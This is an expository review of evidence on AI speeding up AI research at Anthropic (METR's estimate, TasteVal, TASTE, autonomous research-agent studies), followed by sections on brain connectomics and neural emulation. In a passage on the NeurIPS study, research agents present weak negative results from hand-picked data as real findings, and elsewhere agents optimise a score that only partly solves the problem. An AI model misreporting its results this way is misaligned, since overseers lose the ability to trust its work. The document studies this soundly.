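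Chalmers anticipated this distinction in 2010. He argued that an explosion needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and that other abilities would rise only if they were correlated with it. He called the strength of these correlations an open question, though he suspected enough abilities would be correlated to make an explosion interesting.

Acceleration in one narrow area could also spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Chalmers similarly argued that a system may be able to build something with an ability it lacks itself. An AI that was better than people only at designing AI might therefore produce a successor that was better than them at most intellectual tasks.

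## What has been measured about AI doing AI research

Good's argument depends on machines becoming better than people at designing machines. By late 2026 researchers had measured parts of this ability, often inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic divides AI development into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. There is much stronger evidence that AI can do the engineering than that it can do the research.

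### Lines of code and staff surveys

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

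Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation is

*U* = *M*ᵝ

where *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in total output. If coding took half their time, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The calculation assumes that AI hasn't sped up the rest of the job, such as thinking and talking to colleagues.

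The answer changes little if coding is more or less of a bottleneck than this. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will have moved time from coding to thinking, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce that much code. In one of Kwa's examples, coding is 23 times as fast, takes up only 17% of researchers' time, and leaves them 2.75 times as productive. If extra code can largely replace other work, researchers will have moved time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase in code.

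The estimate falls if new code is worth less than old code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. The comparison included only ten developers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for wordier code would lower the estimated productivity gain to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

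If researchers became 2.5 times as productive, AI progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Under a rough formula that Kwa cites, the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, so 2.5 times the labour would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

Surveys may overstate how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay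 considers this very unlikely.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa mentions that developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions needed better framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

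### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, so Mythos Preview exceeds a skilled researcher at this task, at least one who has only a day. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

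In another project, which gave Claude more freedom, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, the human researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

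The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The comparison was also uneven because the agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week. More importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had become very good at raising the score, but this only partly solved the problem.

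Anthropic also tried to test judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

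These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How Claude compares with a researcher over a whole project depends on how often the researcher chooses badly, which Anthropic doesn't report. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement, since every model was tested on the same moments.

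### METR's estimate of overall progress

None of these tests measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

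METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

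Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

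Faster progress could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

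Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen it are uncertain.

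Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had given a lower figure, acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a longer version, which METR read in private, put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

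Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because capabilities grow through both better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three to bring the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold speed-up in finding methods. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

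Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that labour currently has to speed up about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

The agreement between these figures is weak confirmation, because one rests on a chain of rough assumptions and the other on the kind of self-report that has proved misleading before. By the formula Kwa used, research would go twice as fast if researchers were only about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 was for the spring of 2026 and counted only help with coding, so it doesn't rule out a higher figure by October.

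### Choosing experiments

Most of these measurements mix research taste with coding skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated them by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, described each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip or 120 hours in total.

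Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they hadn't used. In it, the Researcher picks the best 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text in all nine languages.

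Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure was how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, needing about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

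Opus 5.5's lead is less certain than it sounds, because results varied enormously between tasks and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI did all of a laboratory's research, taste improving at the recent rate would probably be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

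The models rarely did anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty. Most either tuned an existing recipe or combined known components, and none had a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because the process is partly random. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any one-off improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

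### Judging proposals

A benchmark with almost the same name, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), gave a very different result. It tested whether models can tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

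Guessing would score 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs it would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

The correct answers on TASTE are researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful, and experts can misjudge that in advance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. Disagreeing with experts about a proposal therefore doesn't prove bad taste, though the AI's ideas in this study did turn out worse.

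### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out entire research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. It could use the internet but couldn't look up the answer, because the original papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

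The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed. The authors gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then rejected their own hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as real findings.

Lack of time doesn't explain the agents' failures, even though the authors had worked on their questions for months. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of the model credit unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

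Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Other studies from the autumn had similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. AI agents did much worse than the human communities, mainly because they were worse at turning a general direction into a concrete approach. They still did worse when they produced up to 17 times as many proposals. This comparison measures similarity to human choices, so it would penalize a good idea that nobody had pursued. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five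 papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop, but low in novelty and generality.

### Whether the results conflict

TasteVal may only appear to contradict the other studies, because its tasks left out most of what the agents in the NeurIPS study got wrong. In TasteVal, somebody else chose the problem, and every experiment produced a score that showed whether the Researcher was making progress. In TASTE, the models had to judge proposals without running experiments. The agents in the NeurIPS study could run experiments but had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

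Opus 4.8 failed on both NeurIPS questions but reached 0.84 times the efficiency of the best experts on TasteVal, so the models' ages don't explain the difference. It chose good experiments only when it had a score to improve.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so they might have done worse without it too. But a much weaker model, Opus 4.5, lost a similar share of its efficiency.

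### Where AI is ahead of its makers

AI is now better than a skilled researcher at optimizing code for a fixed measure. On TasteVal's short tasks, the best model also chooses experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts. The results of both kinds of task can be checked. In ordinary programming, Claude writes far more code than Anthropic's engineers do, but many of the staff consider its code only about as good as theirs.

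People still seem better at choosing which questions to ask, recognising when the evidence doesn't answer them, and abandoning an approach that isn't working. The evidence for this is thinner, because these skills are hard to score and most of the studies are small. The claim does fit Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

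None of these tests compares AI with a company's whole research staff, so they don't show that AI exceeds the team that builds it. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while fundamentally new ideas arrive years apart. METR's estimate gives this argument some support, since progress appears to have sped up while people still set most of the direction.

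Anthropic suggests that research taste may also improve like other abilities. Skill at choosing experiments has been doubling every few months on TasteVal. But TasteVal doesn't test how well AI chooses problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this part of taste may improve more slowly.

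## What neuroscience can map in a brain

People who doubt that a machine can exceed its makers are right that nobody fully understands the human brain. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's nervous system, but less than a millionth of a human brain in similar detail. They have never recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal.

Researchers need one set of tools to map a brain's wiring and another to record when its neurons fire. They have made much more progress on the wiring maps, which are called connectomes.

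### How researchers make a connectome

Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and many structures in the brain are ten or twenty times smaller. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), tracing the finest fibres takes images whose three-dimensional pixels measure a few tens of nanometres across, or less. Most researchers therefore use electron microscopes:

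1. They treat the dead animal's brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres, one millimetre of tissue makes 25,000 slices.
3. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).
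4. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
5. People look for mistakes in the tracing and correct them, which neuroscientists call proofreading.

The software makes mistakes by splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging pieces of different neurons into one. Even a very low error rate causes trouble because a fibre can run through many slices. If the software had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a fibre at each slice, it would lose about 92% of the fibres that cross 25,000 slices.

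Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tool trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognize realistic neuron shapes. It rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape, and Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

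### Bigger brains and coloured neurons

Expansion microscopy, a newer method, avoids electron microscopes by making the brain tissue bigger. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel pulls the tissue apart evenly, so details that were too small for a light microscope become large enough to see.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, combines expansion with protein barcodes that help software tell neurons apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary tracing to following one line on a black-and-white subway map, to which the barcodes add colour.

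Researchers made 18 variants of a protein that spreads throughout a neuron, and put the gene for each variant into a virus. When they injected a mixture of the viruses into a living mouse's brain, each neuron took up a random selection, usually three to six of the 18. There are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible combinations. They then sliced the tissue, expanded it fivefold, and stained and photographed it in seven rounds to find out which proteins each neuron contained. About 80% of the cells had a combination that no other cell in the sample shared.

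The barcodes help software separate neighbouring neurons and recognise two fragments as the same neuron even when the tissue between them is missing. Together these improvements let the software trace a neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. The staining also labels particular molecules at synapses, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

This was a small pilot study on a sample of about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is roughly 50,000 times larger. E11 Bio aims to increase the volume tenfold each year, and at that rate it would reach a whole mouse brain in almost five years. The method also involves injecting viruses into a living brain, so it would be hard to use on people.

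### The record so far

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the connectomes that researchers had completed or started. The table updates that list.

| Animal | Largest map | Neurons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete in 1986, with about ten more datasets since |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Complete in 2024 |
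| Fruit fly, adult male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete, with results published in September 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | Roughly 100,000 | Images and automatic tracing complete by 2025, proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 | Published in 2025, mostly not proofread |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | About 16,000 | Published in 2024, with 104 neurons fully proofread |

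The first worm connectome took 15 years to make. Its makers tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it wasn't powerful enough, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine images from five worms, so their map doesn't exactly match any one animal.

The male fly is the largest animal with a complete connectome. According to Janelia Research Campus's *Male CNS Connectome*, the map covers the central brain, the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can use it to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. The project took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI's help, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, close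 to Schons's figure for proofreading a fly neuron.

A second complete map of a fly brain also let researchers compare the sexes. Just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ from their female counterparts, but they make so many connections that 12% of the male brain's neurons are wired differently.

The maps of the mouse and human samples are much less complete than their neuron counts suggest. Software has detected 523 million synapses in the mouse sample, but Payne and colleagues report that thoroughly tracing only about 1,500 of its neurons took years and more than a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 per neuron.

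### What a whole mouse or human brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their report, projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in a brain gives a rough price for mapping it.

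| Cost per neuron | Fruit fly (140,000 neurons) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At $100 per neuron, a large government programme could pay for a mouse connectome, but a human one would be unaffordable. At $1 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost less than many scientific instruments, but a human one would still cost tens of billions of dollars.

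The cost halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025. To fall from $100 to $1 in another five years, it would have to halve every nine months.

The table also assumes that a neuron costs the same to map in every animal, which is clearly wrong. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, or $70 billion for a mouse. The British foundation Wellcome gave a lower estimate in 2023. According to Schons's summary of its report, imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project could take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also cites Wellcome's figure of about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically. Proofreading therefore makes up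 86% to 95% of the total.

Much of the disagreement is over how long people spend on each neuron. Wellcome estimates that the manual work for a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or a little under three hours per neuron. At Schons's 40 hours per neuron, it would take 1.4 million person-years.

Better software would cut costs far more than cheaper microscopes would. If PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimated proofreading cost would fall to between about $90 million and $260 million. Nobody has tested this at that scale, but the possible saving explains why Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons extrapolates to about $100 billion for a first human connectome.

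Storage is also a problem. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If each pixel is a cube 10 nanometres across and takes up two bytes, the images fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain would need more than two thousand times as much. Software can compress the images heavily, but Payne expects researchers will have to process them as they arrive instead of keeping all the raw data.

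### Progress towards a whole mouse brain

No laboratory has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, and the largest current projects cover only a small part of one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of this work through a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. A Harvard-led project is to image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the brain, according to the grant summary in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. The project runs until August 2028. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has NIH funding to map another 10-cubic-millimetre piece.

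Schons reports that the programme also aims to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. The programme is still looking for methods that can scale that far. *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, NIH's call for proposals to develop them, closes in February 2027. E11 Bio has an earlier target, and in December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the cost of the electron-microscope route.

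Researchers are much less confident about human brains. Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, told the New York Times that a human connectome felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now (Zimmer, 2025). But the obstacles are size, cost and labour, and all three have been getting easier to overcome.

### Recording neurons at work

A connectome comes from dead tissue, so it can't show what the neurons were doing. Researchers have to record that activity in a living brain. They have four main methods, each with an important limitation.

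Electrodes detect the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons fire. They can time a spike to within a millisecond, but they pick up only nearby neurons, and it can be hard to tell which neuron produced which spike. Recording from a whole brain this way would mean filling it with needles, which damage the tissue they pass through.

Calcium imaging uses light instead. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically engineer animals to make a protein that glows in response to calcium, and film the brain through a microscope. They can watch far more neurons, but the glow fades slowly and the microscope often takes only a few images a second. If a neuron fires 50 times a second and the microscope takes two images a second, about 25 spikes blur into each image.

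Voltage imaging works similarly, with proteins that respond directly to the neuron's voltage. It can be fast enough to detect single spikes, but the signals are faint and the recordings are short.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery or genetic engineering, so it is common in research on people. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds, and each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons.

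| Method | What it can distinguish | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Single spikes | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons |
| Calcium imaging | Single neurons, but often not single spikes | About a million neurons in a mouse, 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, or half of a worm's neurons |
| Voltage imaging | Single neurons, at close to the speed of spikes | Tens of thousands of neurons in a zebrafish larva |
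| fMRI | Neither neurons nor spikes | A whole human brain |

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard, nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain, even at the slow speed of calcium imaging, let alone fast enough to capture individual spikes.

It may seem odd that researchers can record a million neurons in a mouse but not all 300 in a worm. The worm's main advantage is its size, but it won't keep still. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 crawling worms, at 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes per worm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Sixteen minutes is less than a thousandth of a worm's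 two-week life. (Most of a worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes at all, so in worms the main difficulty is coverage.)

In larger animals, most of the brain is too deep for microscopes to see. A microscope that scans more tissue also measures each neuron less often. Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 measurements per neuron per second, which comes to 14 billion a second for a mouse. Today's largest recordings capture a million neurons at about 20 images a second, or 20 million measurements a second. That rate would have to increase 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human.

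### Why wiring is ahead of activity

Recording of neural activity has also improved quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can collect per second, which depends on the number of neurons and the recording speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But researchers are still mapping structure faster than activity, and the gap will probably widen as they move to larger brains.

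A brain's wiring is easier to map than its activity is to record, mainly because the wiring can be mapped in dead tissue. A laboratory can spend five years photographing one brain, share the slices among 20 microscopes, and photograph a slice again if the first image is poor. A recording has to capture all the neurons at the same moment, in an animal that is alive and preferably behaving normally. More money can buy more microscopes for mapping the wiring, but a living mouse's brain would still be opaque. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see no fundamental limit on mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain, but expect complete recordings of one to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

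The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same animal's wiring. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google filmed about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it performed simple tasks, then photographed its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. For a mouse or a person, researchers would have to infer most of the brain activity from the wiring and molecules in dead tissue, which they can't yet do reliably.

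## Why a wiring map does not yet explain or reproduce a brain

Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

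The magazine Asterisk published a history of the attempts in 2025. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the worm's motor circuits, and their virtual worm could respond to a poke on the head but did little else. They didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple, who planned to study living worms by controlling their neurons with light, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm, a collaboration that started at about the same time, still exists but has made little progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the past ten years. The Asterisk article attributes the slow progress to a lack of data.

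### What the wiring leaves out

A neuron's behaviour depends on many things that a connectome omits or leaves unclear:

- **Strength.** The size and number of synapses give only a rough idea of how strongly one neuron affects another.
- **Sign.** The wiring doesn't always reveal whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and some neurons release chemicals that do each.
- **Ion channels.** These proteins let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, and they determine how it responds to its inputs.
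- **Neuromodulators.** Some chemicals drift between cells and change how whole circuits behave. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins, called neuropeptides, that can carry signals in this way.
- **Gap junctions.** These pass electrical signals directly from one cell to another. The 1986 worm map lists about 600, but the fly connectomes don't include them.
- **Glia.** Brains also contain cells that aren't neurons, and nobody knows how much detail about them an emulation needs.
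- **Learning.** A connectome records a single moment, so it misses the changes that learning makes, including changes in how easily neurons fire.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how much these omissions matter. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they switched on one neuron and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

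They then used the connectome to simulate the same experiment. The wiring helped somewhat, since directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. Across all pairs, the simulation fitted the measurements worse than simply predicting the average response for every pair.

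Wrong guesses about strength and sign explained only part of this. When Randi and colleagues chose the values that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. It was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release many of the chemicals that travel outside synapses. In normal worms, then, some of the signals travel by routes that aren't on the map. (The worms were immobilised and less active than usual, so the results might differ in a crawling worm.)

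### Why recordings don't fill the gaps

An obvious remedy is to record the brain's activity and adjust the model until it matches. Unfortunately, many different models can match the same recording. Suppose neuron C receives signals from A and B, and its response is

C = *a* × A + *b* × B

If A and B always fire together, with a strength of 1 each, and C's response is 10, the recording shows only that *a* + *b* = 10. Both could be 5, or *a* could be 15 and *b* −5, in which case B inhibits C. More recordings of the same kind won't distinguish these possibilities, but switching on A alone will, because C's response then equals *a*.

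*Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* describes a search that found around 4,500 versions of one artificial network that all approximated the same target responses. Real neurons have far more unknowns than that network. Models that agree under one set of conditions can also disagree under another. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, a 2026 study, simulated neurons with different ion-channel settings could produce similar activity until the conditions around the cell changed.

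Wiring limits how a network can behave, but often doesn't determine its behavior. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* showed this with pairs of artificial networks. One network stood in for the brain. The other had the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties, and learned to reproduce the first one's activity. However, a summary of the work on the seminar site World Wide (2024) reports that recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. This matters for large brains, where researchers can't record every neuron.

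Knowing what a circuit does can also help predict its activity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with the fly's real wiring, trained to perform a visual task. The model correctly predicted which direction of motion certain cells respond to. A version with the same wiring but random cell and synapse properties could predict whether cells prefer light or dark, but predicted their preferred direction poorly. The method needs a well-defined task to train on, and for much of the brain nobody can state one.

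### A working model of a fly's brain

Despite all these gaps, a simple model based on wiring can predict a surprising amount. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly. They used the connectome and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, and treated all the neurons as otherwise identical. Each neuron follows two equations:

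d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the effect of recent input. *T* and *τ* are 20 and 5 milliseconds, and set how quickly the voltage and the input fade, respectively. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two neurons, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. By these equations, a resting neuron fires if signals arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

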